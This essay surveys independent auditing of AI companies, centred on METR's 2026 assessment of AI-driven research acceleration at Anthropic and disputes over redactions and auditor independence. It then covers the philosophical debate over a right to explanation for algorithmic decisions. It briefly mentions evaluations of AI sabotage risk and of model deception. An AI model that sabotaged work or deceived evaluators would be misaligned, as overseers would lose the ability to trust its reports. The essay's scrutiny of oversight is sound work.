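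An auditor at level 4 has to start from something that a company can't easily leave out, such as its use of computing power. If a company's chips ran at full capacity for a month but its declared projects account for only 80% of the work, the company has to explain the other 20%. Since a dishonest company might falsify those figures too, Brundage and colleagues add hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and several audit teams that don't depend on one another.

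Few ordinary purposes would justify a level 4 audit, but Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying a US-China agreement on AI safety, where each side would expect the other's companies to cheat whenever they could. With stakes that high, a very sceptical party wouldn't rely on a level 3 audit. Domestic regulators may eventually want level 4 as well, if systems become so capable that even a small remaining doubt is intolerable.

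Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

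### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most informative test of confidential access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It assesses how much AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. The answer matters to the public because if each generation of models helps build the next one faster, there is less time to find and fix their flaws.

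According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Their work was equivalent to that of two and a half full-time people, or about half a year of one person's work. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. The review resembles a level 2 audit in length and access, although it addressed one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole.

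METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it was very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It guessed, again with much uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

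Readers can dispute all of that, but the rest is harder to assess because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

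Those rights are valuable because they let readers know that the missing passages matter, which readers of a redacted report ordinarily can't tell. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outside opinion would have been most useful on this material. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the absence of any observed bottleneck to further acceleration one of the assessment's central conclusions, and regrets that Anthropic redacted material on that point too.

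Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because publishing a method that makes AI research faster could hasten what METR was trying to measure. The reason is also convenient, since the redactions keep information from critics as well as competitors. The same problem complicates Cotra's hope that companies will learn from one another's published evidence, because rivals may learn from a detailed account of how a company works to build models faster as well as more safely.

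Confidential access revealed something the public could not have found alone. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to two.

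METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. It also found that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Earlier reviews had shown other ways an outsider with access can be useful. METR (2025) compared the public and private versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) reviewed a report from February 2026 and agreed that the risk of a model automating research was very low, but did not agree that Anthropic had shown this. The company had relied on a small staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It published its original review alongside an updated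 one, so readers can see what it thought before Anthropic promised corrections.

Even careful findings can lose detail in news coverage. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the assessment as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks and used a longer comparison period.

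### Who pays the auditor, and who can dismiss one

Two months before the assessment appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and isn't independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to step aside if she had lived with or dated the people whose books she was checking.

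Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't make its supervisor leave. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies. Anthropic's own criteria for an independent evaluator rule out holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission to see anything depends on that company for access.

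It is less clear that the ties have softened METR's findings. In its reviews, METR faulted Anthropic's evidence in the spring and the company's public wording in the autumn. But Anthropic had some reason to welcome a finding of rapid acceleration, since its chief executive had been citing it as a reason for the industry to slow down. A finding that threatened a product launch would be a better test.

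METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. In other industries, most audit firms take fees from the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can turn auditing into rubber-stamping, as they think happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. Making the fee independent of the result doesn't fully fix this, because an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the company. They suggest that insurers could pay, since insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, or that regulators could run a fund that companies pay into. There is little evidence on how well such arrangements work, and they don't recommend a particular one.

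They propose other safeguards in the meantime. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and people who move between auditors and AI companies should wait before working on an audit of their former employer. No auditor should rely too heavily on one client. Other industries often set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but there are so few advanced AI companies that a specialist auditor might be unable to stay below it.

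Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluation of advanced AI at the end of 2025, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Many others who understand these systems well have worked for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies. Strict independence rules would exclude some of the best-qualified auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's lead.

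Money is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Large firms could supply staff quickly, but staff who don't know what to look for can make only limited use of access.

### Duties in force, proposals and promises

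American law so far requires more disclosure than auditing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

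SB 53 doesn't require companies to hire an auditor, but the framework it makes them publish gives an auditor claims to check. The report on a new model must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing its risks. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. METR had to negotiate a similar right to tell readers about redactions.

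New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in January 2027, covers many of the same issues. Brundage and colleagues note that neither state law covers harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The FRONTIER Act is a federal proposal and will not be binding unless Congress passes it.

Europe comes closer to requiring companies to accept outside evaluation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that complies with the code is presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

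The most explicit American commitment to outside audits is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

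The accord had no deadlines until December. On December 6, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. By then, each is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. The companies should set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

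All this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm for three weeks of queries or by opening every system to it for years. The auditors are to report to the board committee, and none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes a report to the public. For anyone who accepts the publicity requirement, that is a large omission, because a board may learn that its company's controls are poor while the public learns only that the company has an auditor.

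### Whether audits should be compulsory

One argument for requiring companies to admit outside auditors is that voluntary participation is uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic work regularly with outside evaluators, but Brundage and colleagues found Meta, Mistral and xAI less consistent, and knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Companies with something to hide have the most reason to decline. Those that do take part can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication, and an evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. A legal right of access would remove that pressure and answer Gyges's complaint that a company can always withdraw its permission.

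Opponents of mandatory audits can argue that small companies might abandon products they couldn't afford to have audited. If every developer needed a demanding audit, there would be too few qualified auditors, and a legal deadline would reward firms that produced quick, shallow reports. New York City's audit law for hiring tools has shown that employers can comply by publishing figures that reveal little. More audits would also give more people access to valuable secrets.

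Cotra does not oppose audits but sees a more basic difficulty that makes other work a higher priority for now. An auditor checks claims against standards, but companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. At this stage, independent investigators would do more good by forming hypotheses and gathering evidence, as scientists do. A law requiring safety certificates now might produce confident documents that no reliable measurement supports.

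This objection is weaker against audits of narrower claims. An auditor can already establish whether a company ran the tests it reported, whether it followed its own release rules, and whether its public summary matches its private one. METR's reviews did some of this without a settled science of catastrophic risk. A legislature could start by requiring these checks, and could also give every auditor the right to tell the public what a company removed from the report and how much it mattered.

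## The case for a right to explanation

A law requiring audits would entitle inspectors to see the phone company's records, but it would not give the woman the company turned down a right to an explanation. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people often do have such a right, and much of the later debate responds to this paper.

Vredenburgh borrows a theory of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this theory, a right limits what powerful people and institutions may do at their own discretion, because unlimited discretion would have unacceptable results. The argument runs roughly as follows:

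1. A constraint on decision-makers is a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and comes at a tolerable cost.
2. People have a weighty and widespread interest in informed self-advocacy within hierarchical institutions that they can't avoid.
3. Opacity threatens this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives would.
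5. Institutions can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. So people have a right to explanation against these institutions.

A burden is tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it. The complaints of lenders and rival applicants therefore count, along with those of people who want explanations. Most of the controversy is over premises 4 and 5.

### Three abilities

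Informed self-advocacy consists of three abilities. Representation is the ability to tell decision-makers about one's interests and values, especially while they are still setting the rules. Planning, which Vredenburgh calls agency, is the ability to find out what the rules require and act on it, perhaps over years, as people do when they earn qualifications for a job. Accountability is the ability to make decision-makers correct mistakes and unfair treatment. Planning depends partly on accountability, since it makes little sense to spend three years improving a credit record if a clerical error could undo the work and nobody would fix it.

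These abilities matter most in hierarchies, where a few people set rules for many others and knowledge of how the institution works is spread among the staff. The people at the top may abuse their power or know too little about those below them. These abilities also matter more when people can't leave. Nobody can opt out of the criminal courts, and few can do without work or credit, so Vredenburgh counts some private employers and lenders as non-voluntary too.

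Two familiar ideas about fairness support premise 2. It is wrong to punish people who had no chance to learn the rules and obey them, and a competition is unfair if only some competitors can find out what it takes to win. Neither idea is about computers, and a paper bureaucracy can violate the right as easily as an algorithm can. Vredenburgh's paper opens with an example from Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which officials arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without ever telling him the charge.

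### The teachers and the IMPACT scores

Vredenburgh's main example of opacity comes from the public schools of Washington, D.C. In 2009, when only 8% of the city's eighth graders were at the expected level in mathematics, the city introduced IMPACT, a system for rating teachers. For some teachers the rating included a value-added score, a statistical estimate of how much they had raised their pupils' test results. A contractor, Mathematica Policy Research, developed the model used to calculate the score. After colleagues lost their jobs, Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

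According to Labor Notes' *D.C. Teacher Evaluation Errors Burn Teachers and Students*, the education reporter John Merrow counted nearly 600 dismissals over several years, most of them because of IMPACT scores. The statistical model probably played no part in many of these dismissals. In the 2012–13 school year it covered only 440 of about 4,000 teachers, and their ratings also depended on other things, such as classroom observations.

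Secrecy was only part of the problem. Mathematica Policy Research's *Measuring Teacher Value Added in DC, 2012-2013 School Year* sets out the method, including nine changes from the year before, with tables of coefficients. A statistician could learn a good deal from it, but a teacher who wanted to know why her rating had fallen, and what to do about it, would have needed someone to explain it.

In December 2013 the school district announced that some of that year's ratings were wrong. *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in ‘Value Added’ Scores* (Ujifusa, 2014) reported that 22 teachers had been rated too low and 22 too high. The district had fired one teacher as a result and was trying to reinstate that person. The contractor had found the fault itself. In an email quoted in HuffPost's *Minor Glitch Leads To Major Criticism Of Michelle Rhee's Signature Initiative*, the district called the fault "a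 small technical error" and admitted that it had also not clearly communicated how much weight it gave to observations by different kinds of observer.

The two mistakes bear on Vredenburgh's argument differently. A clear account of the rules would have prevented the confusion about observations. It would probably not have revealed the technical error, because a teacher can understand how a score is supposed to work without being able to tell that a program has miscalculated hers. The 22 teachers with inflated ratings also had no reason to complain. Explanations were still needed after the error was found. Education Week (2013) reported that the president of the teachers' union demanded to know, among other things, what had caused the error, which teachers it had affected and what it had done to each of them.

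### Rules, reasons and causes

Vredenburgh distinguishes three kinds of explanation. An intentional explanation gives the motives on which somebody acted. A causal explanation identifies the cause, which need not be a motive. For example, a woman may fail to collect a friend from the airport because she has fallen ill. A normative explanation gives the reasons that count in favour of an action, so it is a kind of justification.

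Representation and accountability mainly require normative explanations, which state the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, or for applying it in a given case. When the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it asked the public to comment. Few people could have commented usefully without knowing what the proposal was and why the commission favoured it. It would not have been enough to ask them whether internet providers should treat all data equally.

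Planning mainly requires causal explanations, which combine the rule with general facts about what causes the outcome the institution cares about, such as repaying a loan. For a teacher in Washington, the normative explanation would say how much test results count and why the district thinks they reflect good teaching. The causal explanation would add which ways of teaching tend to improve results. Neither would trace how the computer arrived at her own score. Vredenburgh's proposal therefore differs from most technical work on explaining AI, which tries to account for individual outputs.

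Vredenburgh argues that knowing the general method is often enough to find a mistake, even without the history of the decision, where the mistake would be. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian system that checked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. A fruit picker might earn A$26,000 in half the year and claim benefits in the other half, when she earns nothing. The system would calculate her income as A$1,000 every fortnight and send her a debt notice for benefits she was entitled to. Once she knows how the system works, she can see the mistake without access to her file.

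Motives are also hard to establish from a single case. US discrimination law therefore lets plaintiffs point to suspicious patterns across many decisions, and then requires the employer to justify the practice behind them.

### Explanation or evidence

A sceptic might say that people need evidence of wrongdoing more than explanations. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, a young American with bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs and got none of them. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. No employer explained anything, but the test result alone was enough for his father to file a discrimination complaint.

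But Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Vredenburgh thinks that most people in Behm's position would not have recognised the score as evidence of anything. Similarly, a woman who learns that she lost out on a job because of her credit score may not know that the employer uses credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that they are probably a poor one. She would need to know the employer's reasons to see what was wrong with them.

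Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, has nearly the opposite worry. An applicant may fully understand a lender's explanation that her credit history is too short, but be unable to check it, test what would change the result, or compare her treatment with anyone else's. Even with evidence, she may have nowhere to appeal, or the appeal body may lack clear standards or the power to order a correction.

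Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. In the disputes that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. This is weak evidence of what access would do for everyone else, because people with strong cases are more likely to sue and to get evidence. Also, one researcher did all the coding, and counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which winners would tend to be able to do. Stewart therefore uses the figures to identify where challenges fail, and makes no causal claim.

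Behm's case is compatible with that of Stewart's applicant. A person needs to know both the facts and the rule to tell whether a fact matters and whether the institution followed the rule. Premise 4 is more plausible if explanations only have to be an essential part of the protection.

### Expense and free experts

Premise 5 faces a dilemma. A simple explanation may leave out whatever mattered, while a detailed one will be useless to anyone who can't afford an expert. An institution could tailor each explanation to its recipient, but it would have to collect a great deal of information about people and record every detail of every decision.

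Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people only a high-level description of the rules, together with free experts who can help them use it. Welfare caseworkers and union representatives already do this kind of work. When Indiana tried out an automated system for deciding welfare eligibility, people received notices that said "failure to cooperate". Previously they could have phoned a caseworker to find out which signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call. An expert who deals with many people can also spot patterns that none of them could see alone, such as a dozen applicants with the same illness failing the same personality test.

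Existing law provides some evidence that the burden of giving explanations is bearable. *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (2025) finds that the United States, Canada, the European Union, China and Poland already entitle credit applicants to explanations in some circumstances. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that US lenders are still required by statute to give specific reasons for a refusal, although the regulator withdrew its guidance on complex models in 2025. But giving a short list of reasons is a much smaller burden than what Vredenburgh proposes, because no lender has to explain why its rule is a good one or pay for someone to help the applicant argue with it.

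Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reach a similar view of caseworkers but start from counterfactual explanations, which computers can generate cheaply. They conclude that most people would need help to use them to contest a decision. They leave open how much expense a right to explanation could justify.

### Gaming the rules

Disclosing a rule can also make it less effective. If a university ranking gives credit for recreational facilities because they tend to correlate with student welfare, a university can build a swimming pool and rise in the ranking without making its students better off. This harms third parties, such as students who rely on the ranking.

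Vredenburgh replies that causal explanations point people towards things that produce the desired outcome. An applicant who learns what makes borrowers likely to repay, and changes accordingly, becomes a safer borrower without cheating anyone. This works only to the extent that the rule itself is based on causes. Vredenburgh also wants institutions to disclose the rule, and if it relies on a proxy, the applicant will learn about the proxy too. A teacher who knows she is evaluated on test results could raise her score either by teaching better or by drilling her class on old exam papers.

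Gaming also tends to favour people who are already well off. Huang and Grote warn that such people are better able to adjust their behaviour to a model, which could widen inequality over time. Secrecy has a similar drawback, because well-connected people often learn unwritten rules from friends and colleagues. Free expert help would spread this knowledge more evenly, but it would also increase gaming overall. How much harm that would do depends on the rule. Applicants can't change their age, and an applicant who pays off her debts to impress a lender does have less debt.

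### Which decisions the right covers

Some processes are too complex for any simple description to be fully accurate. Vredenburgh's right applies differently to these depending on the stakes. If a decision is minor, there is no right to explanation. If it is serious and imposes harms or withholds something people are entitled to, the institution may not use an opaque procedure that leaves people unable to learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits, such as jobs, rougher explanations are enough, provided they put the competitors on an equal footing. The free experts could then be AI systems, with human experts kept for appeals.

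Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024), in *Algorithmic decision-making*, question whether people's right to explanation should depend on how high the stakes are. One difficulty is that an institution can't always tell how serious its own decision is, because that may depend on what other institutions are doing. Being rejected for one job is usually a small matter, but Behm was rejected for every job he applied for. The phone contract looks minor too, but it would not be if landlords and banks used the same score.

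### Whether other protections work better

*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) mainly disputes premise 4. Karlan and Kugelberg consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (the idea that citizens must be able to accept the principles behind the rules they live under), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that in most cases each is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or a worse way to secure what people want from it. The claim that some explanations are impossible to obtain also counts against premise 5, since no amount of money or effort could produce them.

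The third version is closest to Vredenburgh's. The objection that it is superfluous has some force against her use of existing law. If credit law, employment law and administrative procedure already require explanations, that suggests the burden is tolerable, but also that people have little need of a new right. Vredenburgh could accept this, because she aims partly to explain why such laws are morally justified, and a moral right doesn't become superfluous when a legislature enacts it. The objection does more damage to campaigns for new legislation where existing laws already work.

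Karlan and Kugelberg also object that advocates of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science. A central bank, for instance, may set interest rates using economic models that hardly any mortgage holder could follow, yet few people think it owes each of them an explanation. Vredenburgh avoids part of this charge because the right she defends also applies to human institutions. She might add that the bank doesn't judge anyone individually and usually publishes its reasons. But she would still need to explain why a high-level public statement is enough in one case and free personal help is due in another.

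Other critics accept that people need protection but would provide it by other means. Taylor, as described earlier, would have people judge systems by their outcomes. Grote and Paulo, as reported by Huang and Grote, propose that independent institutions establish that models are safe, much as they do for medicines, because most people lack the statistical knowledge to use explanations. Both proposals deny premise 4. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, doubt it without rejecting individual rights altogether. Privacy law has long given people rights they have no time to exercise, and Edwards and Veale fear that explanations will also give people only the illusion of a remedy. They recommend making more use of impact assessments and agencies that act on people's behalf. These agencies would do some of the work of Vredenburgh's free experts, so the practical disagreement is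 smaller than it looks.

### Criteria that have to be discovered

More recently, in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz accept the interest in self-advocacy but argue that protecting it sometimes requires too great a sacrifice. They argue that an explanation can serve self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that somebody else can check it. In some settings, decision-makers can't meet both requirements without making worse decisions.

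In some settings, the decision-maker has to discover the criteria. A welfare office can state in advance that people below a certain income qualify, and anyone can check whether it followed that rule. But a studio hiring a designer may not know what it is looking for until it sees it in a portfolio. If the studio must justify every refusal by criteria that an outsider could verify, it will be tempted to fall back on degrees and years of experience, and will miss some of the best people. Cordasco and Véliz see a parallel in AI systems. They conclude that self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to full explanations, though legality, fairness or trust may still require them in particular cases.

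This undermines one of Vredenburgh's suggestions, that institutions could keep their complex models and explain them with simpler rules. A simple rule that matches most of a model's decisions may misdescribe how the model makes them, as in the earlier example where a rule about credit history stood in for one about postcodes. Such an explanation fails the test of reliability. The institution must then either switch to a model that people can read, which may be less accurate, or offer explanations that may be false.

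The case for a readable model depends partly on how much accuracy is lost and how many more mistakes people can correct in return. Suppose that an opaque model gets 8% of 10,000 applications wrong, a readable one gets 10% wrong, and half of each model's mistakes are wrongful refusals. The opaque model wrongly refuses 400 people. If one in ten of them appeals successfully without an explanation, 360 remain. The readable model wrongly refuses 500, so 28% of them would have to appeal successfully, with the help of explanations, to leave the same 360. If wrongful approvals count equally, the figure rises to 48%, because people who benefit from a mistake don't appeal. (This also assumes that no appeal overturns a correct refusal.) Explanations could therefore make up for a gap of two percentage points, but only if they were far more useful to people than most of the displays in the experiments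 on AI advice.

Two points make the conflict less severe. Buijsman would use opaque systems only to support a person, who makes the decision and can explain it. Vredenburgh allows that where staff have so much discretion that the rules are little help in predicting who succeeds, people can plan with general knowledge of what tends to lead to success. An aspiring designer can learn from the careers of other designers without knowing why one studio turned her down.

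The arithmetic also assumes that people contest decisions only to correct them. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, ask whether courts should use more interpretable systems even if they are less accurate, and point out that under some theories of justice, the chance to contest a judgment matters as a form of respect. Under those theories, a loss of accuracy might be acceptable even if no appeal succeeded, though this argument is no longer based on self-advocacy.

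### If audits and appeals catch most errors

Suppose that a city audits its teacher ratings well and hears every appeal. What explanations would add depends on the kind of fault.

| What is wrong with a teacher's rating | What would probably reveal it |
|---|---|
| The program miscalculated her score | Rechecking the calculation |
| Her file lists pupils she never taught | Showing her the file |
| Teachers in poor areas get low ratings for equally good work | Comparing ratings with other evidence across schools |
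| The rule suits most teachers but not her | Telling her what counted against her |
| The rule rewards the wrong thing | Stating the rule and the reasons for it |

Huang and Grote give the example of a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong figures for her debt or income. An explanation might happen to expose the error, but the bank could find it more reliably by asking her to confirm her record.

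Another of their cases shows where an explanation is hard to replace. A hospital's model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegans often get too little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much. An audit could correctly report that the model is 95% accurate. Once the man learns that the prediction depended on his diet, he has reason to think he is among the 5% the model gets wrong, provided that he or a caseworker knows enough about iron to make the connection.

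Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right, though nobody seems to have counted them. Even if the cases are rare, the interest in explanation can still be widespread, because people don't know in advance whether they will be among the exceptions. And if an arrangement must be justifiable to each person, a wrongly fired teacher's complaint can't be dismissed merely because few others share it. What everyone else would have to give up to prevent her dismissal can still count, and for a minor decision, the sacrifice required may well be too great.

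People would still need explanations for planning and representation even if audits and appeals caught every mistake. A teacher can't learn from an audit certificate how to earn a better rating next year, and winning an appeal doesn't give her a say in how much test results should count. Huang and Grote complain that the critics' alternatives leave out this kind of individual agency. However, a city could meet much of the need by publishing its rules, its reasons and what it knows about good teaching once for everybody. Vredenburgh's proposal is less personal than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests, and the personal part comes mainly from the free expert.

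Vredenburgh also thinks it is sometimes better to reduce the need for self-advocacy. An applicant badly needs to know how a score works if every lender uses it, but if lenders use several different models, she can try another lender.

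## Autonomy and knowing what shapes one's life

A woman refused by one lender may get credit from another, but she still has to manage her finances for years without knowing how lenders will react to what she does. Vredenburgh counts this kind of planning as part of informed self-advocacy. Other philosophers begin with personal autonomy, the ability to shape one's life by one's own goals and values. They ask what a person needs to know to live that way, whether or not she ever argues with an institution.

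*Algorithms and Autonomy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) combines two kinds of theories about autonomy. Theories of psychological autonomy concern whether a person's values are their own and whether they are competent to reflect and decide. Theories of personal autonomy concern whether other people give them the room and support to think, plan and act. A secretive credit agency makes it harder for the woman to plan, though it doesn't give her values that aren't her own.

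### Steering by stable patterns

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opaque systems can undermine autonomy even when they work perfectly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To shape her life by her own goals, a person must be able to influence, or at least predict, the decisions that matter most to it.
2. To do so deliberately, she needs to know the stable patterns that link what she does to how those decisions turn out.
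3. A system that is opaque to her hides those patterns.
4. So opaque systems that make life-changing decisions undermine her autonomy.

Step 3 is true by definition. Vaassen calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that she can't grasp the causal explanations of its results. A causal explanation here is a claim about what would change the result. If better references would have got an applicant the job, with everything else the same, her references explain the rejection. She doesn't need to know how the system represents references, or whether its code mentions them. She may also want the explanation years before any decision, while she can still improve her references.

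Vaassen's example is GOV-1, an imaginary system that handles every application for a government job. It chooses better candidates than any team of people or rival program could. Rejected applicants can ask for reconsideration by other means, the government takes responsibility for mistakes, and the public trusts the system. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who hopes to work for the government can't tell whether to spend a year abroad or improve her grades. She also can't judge how much the career is worth to her compared with a family, friendships or learning the sitar, because she doesn't know what she would have to do to get it.

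Vaassen adds that people are less responsible for outcomes they had no reliable way to bring about or avoid. If GOV-1 rejects the student, it would be unfair to tell her she should have prepared better.

One objection is that GOV-1, by assumption, picks the best candidates, so the student can just try to become good at the job. This is often decent advice, but it fails to the extent that the system relies on criteria nobody would guess. Vaassen thinks this is a real possibility, because AI systems can pick up patterns that people find very hard to detect. The argument is therefore strongest against systems with surprising criteria. A secret system that rewards what applicants expect it to reward does little harm to their plans, though they would need some assurance that it does so.

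### Explanations that suit an engineer but not an applicant

An explanation can be true and useful to somebody without helping the person the decision affects. Vaassen imagines telling an applicant that her answers activated node 64879508 of a network, which activated a second node and inhibited a third, and that this pattern produces a refusal. Such details might help an engineer find a bug, and an auditor's report might give the applicant good grounds to trust the system or to appeal, but she could not learn from either what to do differently.

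A pattern that holds in most circumstances would help her more. If hardly anyone gets a government job without a degree, a school leaver needs to know that, but few people would need to know if leaving numerals out of a Twitter handle raised the chances of a few women with foreign law degrees by 0.02%. Engineers can look for robust patterns by changing a system's inputs, as in the tests of faithfulness, but Vaassen wants researchers to check case by case that they haven't mistaken a correlation for a cause.

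The pattern also has to suit the person's circumstances. Tools that produce counterfactual explanations often look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, but which change is smallest depends on the person. One mortgage applicant may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another postcode, while another may find moving easier. Vaassen therefore wants people to receive a range of realistic options.

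*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that choosing those options gives the decision-maker a great deal of power. A business may steer the applicant towards what it thinks is good for her, or towards what is good for the business. A lender could, for instance, advise her to build up a credit history with one of its own cards. Letting her explore enough alternatives to avoid this would eventually reveal the lender's model, which few firms would agree to.

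### Acting on a decision and making sense of it

Rubel and colleagues think people need information to exercise two kinds of agency. Practical agency is the ability to act on one's plans and values. Cognitive agency is the ability to understand important parts of one's life and decide for oneself what to make of them.

The case of Catherine Taylor illustrates practical agency. The Red Cross turned her down for a job in Arkansas because a background-check company had confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drugs charge. The company said it couldn't alter the sources of its data, so its next quick report would repeat the mistake. Taylor found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her. Once she knows how the mistake arises, she can warn employers and offer them a more careful report. On this account, she has a claim to information because the system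 has restricted what she can do, the effects on her life are serious, and the information would help her correct or reduce them. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors and purports to judge people on things for which they are responsible. She also has a claim to have the false data corrected, since knowing about it would otherwise do her limited good.

Cognitive agency matters more in the case of Carmen Arroyo. In 2015 an accident left her son Mikhail unable to speak, walk or care for himself, and she wanted him to move into her flat when he left treatment. Her building's manager had him screened with a program called CrimSAFE, which reported a disqualifying criminal record without giving any details. The manager refused him, although Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime.

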